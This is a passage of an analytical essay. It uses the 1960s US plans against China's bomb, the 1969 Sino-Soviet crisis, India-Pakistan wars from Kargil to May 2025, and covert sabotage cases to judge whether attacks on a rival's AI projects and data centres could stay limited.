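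The United States never carried out the plans. The Soviet Union would not cooperate, none of the methods looked reliable, and President Lyndon Johnson, who succeeded Kennedy in November 1963, did not want a confrontation during an election campaign. Robert Johnson had also argued, in a study of October 1963, that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, since the United States could strike China and China could not strike back at American territory. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) gives his advice as "present policies require no change". The article's title overstates his influence, since Burr and Richelson could not establish whether the president saw more than a short summary of his work, and National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy remained attracted to the use of force.

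Fear of Chinese nuclear weapons cannot explain this restraint, because China had none. Fear of Soviet weapons may have contributed. Robert Johnson warned that Moscow or Beijing could mistake a limited bombing campaign for the start of a major attack. But most of his objections would have been just as strong without nuclear weapons.

### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

Five years later China had a small nuclear force, and the Soviet Union, its former ally, was threatening to destroy that force. The crisis is the closest Cold War parallel to an attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme. Gerson (2010) reconstructs it in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* from Chinese, Russian and American sources.

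The Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969 began on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. On the night of 1 March, about 300 Chinese soldiers hid there. The next morning another 20 to 30 marched openly across the ice, and when Soviet border guards came to send them away, the Chinese opened fire and killed a number of the guards. Mao Zedong had approved the plan. The Soviet Union had been strengthening its forces on the border and had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous August, and Mao wanted to show that China would resist. Soviet leaders instead concluded that China was becoming more aggressive.

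On 15 March, the two sides fought on the island again, and this time the Soviet Union probably started it. The battle lasted nine hours. China sent about 2,000 men, while Soviet forces used at least 50 tanks and armoured personnel carriers and fired some 10,000 artillery rounds. Casualty figures are unreliable. Gerson notes that one historian put them at 60 Soviet and 800 Chinese in one publication, and at 140 Soviet and 39 Chinese in another.

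Soviet leaders then offered talks while making nuclear threats. On the day of the battle, a Soviet radio station aired a Mandarin broadcast to China saying that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads almost any distance and that China had nothing comparable. Moscow later denied making any threat. When Premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone Mao on 21 March, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, dismissed the Soviet threats as an empty show of strength.

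The signals became harder to dismiss in the summer. In June, Soviet bombers practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 13 August, Soviet troops ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers in Xinjiang, thousands of kilometres west of Zhenbao. Five days later Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Moscow put similar questions to foreign communist parties. On 27 August, CIA director Richard Helms told the press about some of these approaches. China immediately began to prepare for war, ordering people in its major cities to dig air-raid shelters. Gerson thinks the approaches convinced Chinese leaders that the threat was serious because a government would be unlikely to discuss an attack with other countries unless it might carry it out.

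In September Zhou and Kosygin met. According to the Hoover Institution, the death of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh had given the two governments a chance to start talking. China agreed to reopen border negotiations, but its fear peaked after that. Mao and his defence minister, Lin Biao, suspected that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October the leadership had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. No attack came, and the talks opened that month and ended the nuclear crisis, although, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), the two countries took more than a decade to reach a conclusive settlement.

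Historians disagree about how close the Soviet Union came to attacking China. The Hoover Institution says Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike. Gerson finds no evidence of this and thinks Moscow made its threats to force China to negotiate. The Soviet defector Arkady Shevchenko recalled that Defence Minister Andrei Grechko wanted to use very large nuclear weapons, while General Nikolai Ogarkov warned that even a limited strike could lead to a long war. The US State Department put the chance of an attack at well under half, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took the danger more seriously.

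China's army was probably a stronger deterrent than its nuclear weapons. China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, and most Soviet military specialists doubted that these could survive a first strike. They worried much more about China's threat to answer a nuclear attack with a conventional war lasting years, and Soviet leaders dreaded an invasion by millions of Chinese. By the same logic, a country facing sabotage of its AI projects could deter it with whatever the attacker most fears, such as trade restrictions or cyberattacks.

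The episode fits the stability-instability paradox only in part. Gerson concludes that China's nuclear weapons made it neither bolder nor more cautious when it planned the ambush. Mao was confident that the fighting would stay small because he intended it to, not because China had nuclear weapons. Zhou told a commander that China was fighting "a local border war" and did not want to expand it. Yet seven months later the leadership was fleeing the capital. Accidents could also have made the conflict worse. In a conversation published by the National Security Archive, an American official told a Soviet diplomat that it might escalate if "some junior lieutenant" made a wrong decision.

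The Soviet threats brought China into negotiations but did not stop its nuclear programme. Under MAIM, a threat would have to achieve much more, because the builder would have to give up the project itself. The Soviet threats also frightened Chinese leaders so badly that they mistook an offer of talks for a trap.

### What held governments back

Mutual vulnerability was missing in all three cases, yet the governments involved still limited the fighting or decided against a strike. Restraint therefore does not depend on each side being able to destroy the other, which makes it harder to attribute today's restraint between the United States and China to nuclear weapons. Because mutual vulnerability was missing, these cases also cannot show whether secure nuclear forces on both sides would have made small attacks more tempting.

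Doubts about effectiveness are the best-documented reason for not striking. In 1969 State Department analysts thought that the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying all of China's weapons and would have to expect China to rebuild. Robert Johnson had raised similar objections to an American attack in 1964, when he judged that a delay of four or five years was not worth the risks. An attack on an AI project would probably cause a much shorter delay, though a few months could matter more in a close AI race than they did in the 1960s.

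The value of a delay also depends on how dangerous the rival's project looks. Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable, and his officials kept looking for a way to attack. Robert Johnson thought it would change little, so an operation that might fail and would do serious political damage looked foolish to him. Neither man knew what China would do with the bomb. Officials deciding whether to sabotage an AI project would be equally uncertain, and might find it harder to stay calm because nobody has seen what superintelligence would do.

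Politics could discourage a strike or encourage one. Khrushchev could not easily join the United States against another communist country, and President Johnson faced an election. In 1969 the Nixon administration stayed neutral, partly because Kissinger feared that full American support would encourage the Soviet Union to strike. A different answer to Davydov's question might have made an attack more likely. Restraint that depends on an election or a third country's reply is less reliable than restraint that comes from the weapons themselves.

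Survivorship bias makes the record look more reassuring than it should. Suppose, for illustration, that the fighting in Korea and the crisis of 1969 each carried a 20% chance of nuclear war. There would still have been a 64% chance that both would end without one, so the outcomes alone cannot show whether these conflicts were well managed or narrow escapes. Historians can study leaders who stepped back, but they cannot compare those cases with a clash between nuclear-armed states that ended in nuclear war, because there has never been one.

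The archival record is also incomplete. Governments kept the Soviet pilots secret for about forty years and may have hidden acts of sabotage just as well. Robert Johnson's full 1964 study was still classified when Burr and Richelson wrote, and accounts of the Soviet side of the 1969 crisis rely partly on memoirs and a defector's recollections. The documents may also overstate practical objections, because it is easier for an official to write that a plan needs too many aircraft than to admit he is afraid of it.

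### Limited war in maritime East Asia

American and Soviet troops never fought in Central Europe, where they faced each other most directly. In *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox* (2025), Henrik Hiim and Øystein Tunsjø of the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies attribute much of this to geography. They argue that a limited war is more likely in maritime East Asia today than a land war was in Cold War Europe.

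*The Geography of a U.S.-China War*, a summary of a longer article, explains why neither side dared to start a war in Central Europe during the Cold War. Armies, bases and cities there were packed closely together. A war would have moved fast and killed huge numbers of people, and neither side could easily have told an attack on a battlefield target from an attack on its own strategic forces. Both sides expected that such a war could not be kept small. Losing Western Europe would also have been a disaster for the United States, which made U.S. threats to defend the region believable.

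Hiim and Tunsjø think Taiwan differs on both counts. It is an island, and the two sides could tacitly agree to confine the fighting to it and the surrounding sea and air. Losing it would be bad for the United States but not threaten American survival, and no American trip-wire forces are stationed there. Chinese leaders could therefore persuade themselves that the United States would stay out or fight cautiously. *Another Long Peace?*, a 2018 essay in The National Interest, had already argued that leaders who trust their second-strike capability might risk a war at sea, where red lines are harder to draw than on land.

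Fighting at sea might also lower the nuclear threshold. According to Hiim and Tunsjø, NATO would have needed hundreds of battlefield nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet tank offensive, killing perhaps a million people. In East Asia, a few accurate weapons could destroy an aircraft carrier or an isolated base with far fewer civilian deaths. Hiim and Tunsjø still expect the threshold to be very high. But if fighting at sea does lower it, the geography that makes a war look safe to start also weakens the limit on escalation once the war has begun.

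There has been no US-China war to test the argument, and the Cold War record is mixed. American and Soviet warships confronted each other at sea for decades without fighting a limited war. *Another Long Peace?* argues that the cases differ because the superpowers' forces stayed out of each other's most important territory in Europe, whereas the United States and China both operate in the waters they are contesting. The 1969 Sino-Soviet border crisis raises a different doubt, because the fighting spread to Xinjiang even though it began over an uninhabited river island, a clearly bounded battlefield.

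The argument gives little reason to expect an attack on a data centre to stay limited. Most important AI sites are inside the United States or mainland China, far from the waters around Taiwan. Hiim and Tunsjø note that the United States would have to consider whether attacking targets on the mainland would trigger escalation. A missile strike on a Chinese data centre would raise that problem even if it killed nobody, and so would a Chinese strike on one in Indiana or Texas. A government might accept the risk if a war had already begun and it believed the site was helping its enemy fight.

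The two rivalries are more likely to affect each other through Taiwan's chip factories. These make most of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a blockade or a war around the island could slow AI development without anyone attacking a data centre. American companies would probably suffer more than Chinese ones at first, because export controls already limit what China can buy. This dependence gives the United States more to lose than Hiim and Tunsjø assume. If American leaders believed the chips would decide the AI race, China would have less reason to expect them to stay out of a war over Taiwan, and both sides would find it harder to limit such a war.

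## India and Pakistan under nuclear weapons

In the conflict data, no other nuclear-armed pair has fought as persistently as India and Pakistan. Their main quarrel is over Kashmir, a territory both have claimed since they became independent in 1947. The Line of Control divides it between them. Kapur writes that India would accept that line as a permanent border, but that Pakistan wants more of the territory and has armed and trained militants who fight Indian rule there. Both countries could probably have assembled nuclear weapons by the late 1980s, and both tested them in May 1998.

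Since those tests, five serious crises have begun with an attack by Pakistani troops or by militants whom India linked to Pakistan. India's forces stayed on their own side of the Line of Control in 1999 and 2001–02. They crossed it in 2016 and went further in 2019 and again in 2025.

| Crisis | Trigger | Military action and its limits | Deaths | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the Line of Control | India attacked the heights but did not cross the line | More than 1,000 | Pakistan withdrew under an arrangement brokered by the United States |
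| 2001–02 | Militants attacked India's Parliament | India massed about 500,000 troops but did not invade | 32 in a second militant attack, in May 2002 | India began withdrawing its troops in October 2002 |
| 2016 | Militants attacked an army base at Uri | Indian soldiers raided targets just across the line | 19 soldiers at Uri; the toll of the raids is disputed | Pakistan denied that the raids had happened |
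| 2019 | A bomber attacked a convoy at Pulwama | India bombed a site near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory, and Pakistan replied from the air | 40 paramilitary troops at Pulwama; the toll at Balakot is disputed | Pakistan returned a captured Indian pilot |
| May 2025 | Gunmen attacked tourists at Pahalgam | Both sides used missiles, drones and artillery, but neither invaded | 26 at Pahalgam; probably under 200 in the fighting | Both accepted a ceasefire that the United States helped to arrange |

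### The war at Kargil

In February 1999, the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers signed a declaration promising to prevent nuclear and conventional conflict. Early that year, Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control near Kargil and occupied a strip of territory 150 kilometres long and 8 to 12 kilometres deep. From there they could threaten India's supply routes in Kashmir. The men were soldiers of Pakistan's Northern Light Infantry, supported by insurgents, but Pakistan claimed they were independent fighters.

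India's troops had to attack uphill, mostly above 15,000 feet (4,600 metres), against artillery and machine guns. The government ruled out attacking Pakistan somewhere else on better terms, although India had done so in 1965 after an earlier Pakistani attack in Kashmir. It also kept its aircraft on its own side, which The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon* describes as one of the war's most important limits. India relied on numbers instead, increasing its force in the sector from fewer than 10 infantry battalions in May to more than 50 by late July. It also moved ships into position to threaten a blockade of the port of Karachi.

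Foreign governments told Pakistan to leave, though it had expected them to take its side or at least press India for talks on Kashmir. Pakistan withdrew after President Clinton promised to take a "personal interest" in efforts to settle the dispute. It had lost hundreds of soldiers and gained no territory. The defeat worsened relations between Pakistan's civilian and military leaders, and the army seized power that October.

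### Danger or safety

Kapur's explanation of the war starts with the balance of conventional forces. India's army was about twice the size of Pakistan's, but in peacetime India kept it spread across a large country, so the two sides were roughly equal near the border. After three weeks of mobilisation, India would have had about 25 divisions there to Pakistan's 21, and after six weeks, 28 to 21. Pakistan could hope to do well in a short war but would probably lose a long one.

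If both governments had been sure that no war would turn nuclear, India could have responded to Kargil with a full invasion. Pakistan would have foreseen this and had good reason not to attack. Kapur concludes that Pakistan attacked because a larger war might turn nuclear, which would make India afraid to start one. The same danger would bring in foreign mediators, who might get Pakistan a better settlement than it could win alone.

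Several Pakistani officials told Kapur much the same. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister when Pakistan began its large programme of support for Kashmiri militants around 1989, said her army's senior officers were convinced that India could not reply with conventional war. She said such a war "would have meant suicide not just for one, but for both nations". Jalil Jilani, a senior diplomat, said the possibility that a conflict might "get out of hand" had deterred India. But Kapur held these interviews in 2004, and Bhutto was not in office during Kargil. The interviews are better evidence of how Pakistan's leaders thought in general than of why its generals chose that operation.

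The timing gives Kapur some support too. India and Pakistan fought no war between 1971 and 1999, and Pakistan's programme in Kashmir began soon after it could build a bomb. However, a local revolt against Indian misrule broke out there at the same time, which gave Pakistan a new opportunity. Pakistan had also started wars over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965 without nuclear weapons, and it was helping Sikh insurgents in Indian Punjab by the mid-1980s, so it did not need a bomb to think of using proxies.

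Ganguly (2008), in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, argues that nuclear weapons have reduced the risk of full-scale war in the region and were critical in keeping the crises of 1999 and 2001–02 from becoming full-scale wars. Gerchicoff also concludes that nuclear weapons induced caution at Kargil. Kapur, whose sources included V. P. Malik, India's army chief during the Kargil war, agrees that fear of a nuclear response helped to hold India back. The disagreement is mainly about whether Pakistan would have attacked without the protection of nuclear weapons.

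Nuclear weapons may not explain all the restraint, since Ganguly describes the wars of 1947–48 and 1965, and to a lesser extent that of 1971, as limited too, and neither country had nuclear weapons then. The two armies had little firepower, and their commanders had mostly trained under the British and could predict each other's tactics. They also kept informal agreements against excessive force. Tarapore (2023), in *Conditional restraint*, goes further and argues that Kargil was not a case of nuclear deterrence at all. India had other reasons to stay on its side of the Line of Control. It was winning there, and an invasion might have lost it the foreign support that was isolating Pakistan.

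Kargil can therefore illustrate either account of the paradox. It is consistent with a firm cap on escalation because Pakistan expected no immediate nuclear reply to a small attack, and the outcome depended on military power, since India brought in more troops and won. But India also refused to widen the war, despite heavy casualties among its soldiers, because it was unsure where a wider war would end, which supports the shared-risk account.

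The two accounts can't both explain the decision to attack. Kapur's account fits better, because a weaker state had little to gain from a conflict in which nuclear weapons no longer mattered. It also fits Pakistan's expectation that mediators would hurry to intervene. However, it doesn't explain why Pakistan lost. If the contest had been mainly one of nerve, the side that cared more about Kashmir should have done better.

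### India loses some of its fear

Malik concluded from Pakistan's attack that if Pakistan could fight a limited war without nuclear escalation, India could too. "Kargil showed the way", he told Kapur. Pakistan's planners presumably did not want the attack to have this effect. Other Indian officials came to regard Pakistan's nuclear warnings as bluff. George Fernandes, the defence minister, reasoned that a nuclear exchange would kill part of India's population but might wipe out Pakistan, so Pakistan would not start one.

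India tested this confidence after militants attacked its Parliament in December 2001. It began the largest mobilisation in its history and demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 fugitives, close militant training camps and stop fighters from crossing into Kashmir. In January Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, banned two militant groups, and fewer fighters crossed for a time, but Pakistan never handed over the fugitives. In May 2002 militants killed 32 people at an Indian army camp, most of them soldiers' relatives. India still did not attack, because it had lost the element of surprise, feared a nuclear war and did not want to anger the United States, which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

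The mobilisation seems to have achieved little in Kashmir. Militant incidents there fell by about 11%, from 4,522 in 2001 to 4,038 in 2002, according to official Indian figures. Kapur noted in 2005 that relations had since improved, with a ceasefire and peace talks, and took this as a sign that greater nuclear stability need not lead to more conflict.

The next twenty years make that look too hopeful. After militants killed 19 soldiers at Uri in 2016, India sent soldiers across the Line of Control. Pakistan denied that the raid had happened, so it did not have to retaliate. Washington and Moscow had similarly avoided a wider war by denying their air battles over Korea. In 2019 India sent aircraft and announced the attack itself. Pakistan could hardly deny being bombed on its own territory, and it retaliated the next day.

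This record fits the firm-cap account better than Kargil does. India is the stronger side, and it used more force as it became less afraid of nuclear escalation, which is how Western strategists had feared the Soviet Union would behave in Europe. The two accounts may describe different countries, since Pakistan relied on India's fear of escalation and India gradually concluded that the fear was exaggerated. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* also treats India's growing willingness to use force as a sign that the paradox still applies.

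Another possible explanation is that India attacked more boldly in 2025 because it had better weapons for limited attacks, even if its leaders' estimate of the nuclear danger had not changed. The Strategist's *India and Pakistan* (2019) argued that Pakistan's conventional forces were strong enough to prevent India from punishing it in a small operation with few losses. By 2025, India could hit targets deep inside Pakistan with cruise missiles and drones, without sending pilots or tanks over the border.

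### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan but released little evidence linking it to the group responsible. Most foreign governments still accepted the accusation because Pakistan had supported such groups for decades. India then suspended a treaty on sharing the waters of the Indus river system, and Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to divert the water as an act of war.

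The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, is the most detailed early account of the fighting that followed. Just after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militants. Two were in cities in the heartland of Pakistani Punjab, where India had not attacked since the 1971 war. India deliberately avoided hitting Pakistan's armed forces and called the strikes "non-escalatory". Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, while India said they killed over 100 terrorists. Clary thinks India's figure is unlikely because Pakistan had ample warning and had been moving people out.

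India showed restraint by not attacking Pakistan's air defences first, but this left its aircraft more exposed and may have contributed to its losses. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. It claimed six, and Clary found supporting evidence for up to four. *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, published by the National Bureau of Asian Research, also gives four. Both governments could then have claimed success and stopped, but Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that India's losses were not enough to deter it from attacking again.

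That night, by India's account, Pakistan sent drones and missiles against 15 places in India. Pakistan denied it. India replied on the morning of 8 May with drone attacks on Pakistani air defences, and said it was responding "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistan's public had heard that there was no Pakistani attack, so India's reply looked to them like new aggression. Some of the Indian drones went to Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities, whereas Pakistan's alleged targets were in much smaller places. Each government could believe it was only answering the other, and the exchange continued.

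An attacker's denial can lead to escalation, which is a serious problem for any plan to keep sabotage limited. Denial helped in 2016 because it came from the victim, which then had nothing to avenge. In 2025 the attacker denied responsibility, and this made matters worse once the victim retaliated in public. A government that secretly damaged a rival's data centre could end up in Pakistan's position in 2025. If the rival struck back openly, that government's citizens would see an unprovoked attack and demand a response.

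The worst exchange came on the night of 9–10 May, when India struck at least 11 military sites, including several air bases, one of them Nur Khan, next to the capital, Islamabad. Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time. BusinessWorld reported that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters the attack on Nur Khan "left us with no option but to retaliate". But India says that missiles were already arriving at its bases shortly after 1.10 am Pakistan time, and the blasts at Nur Khan came at about 2.30. If that timing is right, Pakistan had started to escalate before the strike that Dar blamed. Clary thinks neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to strike.

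India did more damage than Pakistan. Satellite images show cratered runways and wrecked hangars at Pakistani bases, but almost no visible damage to Indian ones. The Pakistani bases could still operate. Both countries kept some limits throughout the conflict. No crewed aircraft seems to have entered the other's airspace, their navies did not fight, and ground forces exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir. The shelling there killed more than 50 people, perhaps most of those who died in the conflict. The Stimson Center study records no cyber operations. Either they made little difference or both governments have kept them secret.

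The severity of the May 2025 crisis depends on whether it is judged by deaths or by targets. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call it the worst direct violence between the two countries since the 1999 Kargil war. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, from the British research organisation BASIC, calls it the most severe confrontation since 1971. The Kargil war killed at least five times as many people, but it took place on one stretch of remote mountains, whereas the fighting in 2025 reached both countries' air bases and Pakistan's largest cities. Precise weapons made it possible to attack much more sensitive targets with far fewer deaths. An attack on an AI data centre would probably also hit a sensitive target and kill few people.

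### Nuclear signals and American help

Open nuclear threats were rarer than in many earlier crises. The clearest signal came early on 10 May, when Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on the use of nuclear weapons. Within about three hours, the defence minister said no meeting was planned. The military's announcement may have been meant to warn India or to get the United States to act faster.

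On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving intelligence that officials have not described publicly, he phoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. Clary suggests that American agencies had seen preparations for missile launches or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces. If they had seen a change in nuclear readiness, the nuclear danger rose before the attack on Nur Khan and without any public threat.

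Secretary of State Marco Rubio then spoke to Pakistan's army chief and to India's foreign minister, and appears to have carried Pakistan's offer of a ceasefire to India. The two armies also had a hotline. By India's account, Pakistan's director of military operations called at 9.15 am on 10 May and his Indian counterpart did not answer, officially because he was in meetings. They spoke in the early afternoon and agreed to the ceasefire at 3.30 pm. President Trump announced it about two hours later and said the United States had mediated. India denies the mediation, since it has long insisted on settling its disputes with Pakistan without outsiders.

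BASIC argues instead that such crises end because India and Pakistan have "mutual confidence" that neither will force the other to choose between humiliating defeat and nuclear escalation. A shared fear of nuclear war, long familiarity and a set of agreements between the two governments support that confidence. This is plausible, but such confidence is hard to separate from the complacency behind the paradox. India had probably struck 11 military sites the night before 10 May partly because it trusted Pakistan not to use nuclear weapons. It could then stop on 10 May because it trusted Pakistan not to continue the fighting.

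Bell and Macdonald (2019) suggest why one crisis is a poor guide to the next. They classify nuclear crises by whether either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. In a "stability-instability" crisis, neither side has much incentive to use them first and leaders have good control over escalation, but the same two states can have crises of different types. A strike near a nuclear headquarters could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them, and leaders might not notice that the type of crisis had changed until after they had ordered the strike.

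In 2025 India struck Nur Khan air base, just over a mile from the headquarters of the military body that plans the use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the strike as more dangerous than India intended, and he warned both countries against concluding that they can fight without a risk of nuclear war. In *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, Ganguly expected deterrence to remain robust unless India acquired effective missile defences. India seems to have intercepted many of the few missiles Pakistan fired in 2025. Its defences would be far less reliable against a large nuclear attack, but they might still lead Pakistan to build more weapons.

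The governments also disagree about what ended the fighting, as Pervaiz (2026) discusses in *One Year After Pahalgam*. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) argues that Trump had a point about the nuclear danger, although his claims annoyed India. If Indian leaders think they controlled the escalation themselves, they may be slower to accept help in the next crisis and more willing to start at the level of force where they stopped in 2025.

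### The sites they agreed not to attack

On 31 December 1988, India and Pakistan each agreed not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action, direct or indirect, meant to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations. That wording would cover sabotage and attacks by proxies as well as bombing. The agreement applies to reactors, enrichment plants and other places that hold significant quantities of radioactive material. It came into force in January 1991, and every 1 January since 1992 the two governments have exchanged lists of the sites it covers.

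India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every year without a break, including after Kargil, during the mobilisation of 2001–02 and after the attacks of 2016 and 2019. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) counted the exchange of 1 January 2026 as the 35th in a row, and Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026) confirmed it. That exchange took place less than eight months after the fighting, even though India had suspended the water treaty. An agreement with a narrow purpose can evidently survive when almost all other cooperation between two rivals has broken down.

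As far as anyone has shown, both countries also respected the non-attack agreement during the fighting. Rumours spread that India had struck Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is said to store nuclear weapons. India's air force denied this, and Clary found little to support the rumours except false reports of a radiation leak and videos of uncertain origin, one of them from another war. Even a real strike there might not have clearly breached the agreement, because a secret weapons store is unlikely to be on the lists of facilities that the two countries exchange. According to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, those lists cover civilian nuclear facilities, and each government has doubted that the other's list is complete.

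The agreement didn't protect air bases either, including those with a probable nuclear role. India could therefore comply fully and still make Pakistan fear for its own nuclear forces. Exempting AI sites from attack, as some strategists have proposed, would have the same problem if a rival ran its most important system in an unlisted military building or in a commercial data centre that also did military work.

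India and Pakistan also had little reason to attack the sites they exempted. Bombing a reactor could spread radiation across their shared border, and the attacker would take most of the blame. Their compliance with the agreement is therefore weak evidence that states would spare a target they badly wanted to hit. Destroying a data centre would release no radiation and might delay the project the attacker feared most.

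India's proposal to extend the agreement to civilian and economic targets, which are more like data centres, would have been a better test, but Pakistan has always rejected it. NTI points out that the proposal also conflicts with India's own draft nuclear doctrine, which relies on threatening unacceptable damage to an enemy. Rivals can easily exempt a few sites when neither side's strategy depends on threatening them. MAIM depends on threatening AI sites, so two governments that relied on it to restrain each other could not also promise not to attack those sites.

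### Which lessons apply to AI rivals

The United States and China have no equivalent of Kashmir between them. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* notes that they are separated by vast distances, have no direct territorial dispute and do not face a chronic threat of terrorism from each other. Taiwan is a partial exception, but a war there would not be over a shared border.

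Kapur's theory is harder to apply to AI sabotage because there is no territorial dispute. Pakistan hoped to seize land and then rely on the danger of nuclear war to keep India from widening the conflict to take it back. A saboteur would have no captured land to keep, but it could still count on its rival's fear of a wider conflict. The state that was behind in AI would have the stronger motive for sabotage. But China is much closer to the United States in conventional strength in its own region than Pakistan is to India, so it would need nuclear protection less than Pakistan does.

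AI sabotage has no close equivalent to militant groups either, although governments can use criminal hackers or supposedly independent groups to deny responsibility in much the same way. India's reaction to Pahalgam suggests that this kind of deniability weakens with repeated use. After years of attacks, India needed little new evidence before it acted, and other governments did not insist on more. A state that repeatedly sabotaged its rival's AI projects through intermediaries could expect the rival to blame it for the next suspicious failure, even if that failure was an accident.

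Their shared border has made war between India and Pakistan easier to start, but may also have made it easier to contain. Their armies have shelled each other across the Line of Control for decades, so they have a familiar way to express anger without attacking a major city. The United States and China have no comparable place to do this, and neither has an earlier crisis from which to judge how the other would respond to a physical attack on its AI infrastructure. Distance would give them more time to think in a missile crisis but would do little to slow a cyberattack.

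Washington and Beijing would miss outside mediation most. In 2025 the United States had influence in both India and Pakistan, good intelligence on both armies, and no reputation for toughness to defend in the dispute. Clary doubts that any other country that tried to help was as effective. No state has comparable influence over both Washington and Beijing, so in a crisis over sabotage they would have to rely mainly on their own channels. India and Pakistan also had a military hotline, but on the last morning of the fighting it went unanswered, probably while Indian officials decided what to say.

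## Covert and cyber sabotage against nuclear-armed states

A government that wanted to slow a rival's AI project would probably begin in secret, rather than attack openly as India and Pakistan have mostly done. The United States secretly sabotaged Soviet industry in the 1980s and reportedly did the same to North Korean missiles in the 2010s. The United States and China have also accused each other of breaking into systems that large parts of an economy depend on. The evidence for these operations is uneven, because it comes mostly from participants, anonymous officials and the governments making the accusations.

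| Operation | Reported damage | Did the target know? | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US supply of flawed technology to Soviet buyers, from 1982 | Faulty chips, turbines and factory plans; a pipeline explosion is disputed | Apparently not | None |
| US interference with North Korean missile tests, mid-2010s | Possibly some failed launches | Unclear before a press report in 2017 | More tests |
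| Volt Typhoon, Chinese intrusions into US infrastructure | None so far | Yes | Public warnings, removal of the intruders, private talks |
| Alleged US intrusion at China's national time service, from 2022 | Stolen data, by China's account | Yes, by China's account | Public accusation |

### Flawed goods for Soviet buyers

In 1974 President Nixon barred the sale of the most powerful American computers to the Soviet Union. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, already had a unit called Line X that stole Western technology. A Soviet guest at Boeing once put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. In 1981 France told President Reagan that it had a source inside the KGB, an engineer named Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell. Vetrov had photographed 4,000 documents showing what Line X had stolen and what it still wanted.

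In *The Farewell Dossier*, an article on the CIA's website, the economist Gus Weiss writes that he proposed a use for that list to CIA director William Casey in January 1982. The United States would supply the goods itself, altered to look genuine on arrival and fail later. By his account, faulty computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, a gas pipeline received flawed turbines, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Weiss writes that the Soviet Union never detected the programme.

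Weiss was well placed to know about the programme, but he is not a neutral source because the plan was his. He doesn't name the factories or estimate how much production they lost. It is reasonable to believe that the programme existed and that some of the goods reached Soviet buyers, but there is little public evidence of how much harm the goods did.

The most famous claim about the programme, that it caused an explosion, is also the weakest. The journalist William Safire wrote in a column carried by the Taipei Times (2004) that the sabotage had caused "a huge explosion in Siberia". Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, described a pipeline explosion in a memoir the same year, but a former KGB officer from the region denied that the CIA had caused one. Weiss mentions the turbines but no explosion. He was proud of the programme and had good reason to include what would have been its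 greatest success, although secrecy rules might have kept him from describing it.

If the Soviet Union never found out, its failure to retaliate is not evidence about whether nuclear weapons limit escalation. Even if it had found out, it could hardly have complained without admitting that it had stolen the goods. Weiss also thought the operation would succeed even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything else Line X had collected.

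The AI race offers a close parallel. The United States is again restricting sales of its best computing equipment, and its rival is again making up part of the difference by copying. Chinese developers now do this through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. A government could try to spoil what its rival copies, and the rival might then waste months on a method that seemed not to work, without suspecting sabotage. But Line X wanted particular items, which the CIA could alter before they were delivered, whereas an American AI company sells the same service to customers all over the world and would risk harming them too.

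### North Korea's failed launches

The reported American effort against North Korea's missiles is a rare case of cyber sabotage aimed at the weapons of a nuclear-armed state, as North Korea had tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. In March 2017 the New York Times claimed that a secret US programme had caused at least some of North Korea's many failed launches, according to Feffer's *The Cyberhacking of All Against All*. The Cato Institute also treats the operations as real and says they were meant to degrade missile development around the time of a test.

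Establishing that the sabotage worked is much harder, because new missiles often fail anyway. The Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, failed in about seven of eight tests in 2016, but nobody outside the programme knows how often it would normally fail. If the normal failure rate is 50%, the chance of seven or more failures in eight tests is only 3.5%, and sabotage looks likely. If the rate is 70%, as it might be for a rushed and poorly tested design, the chance is 26%, and bad engineering is a good explanation.

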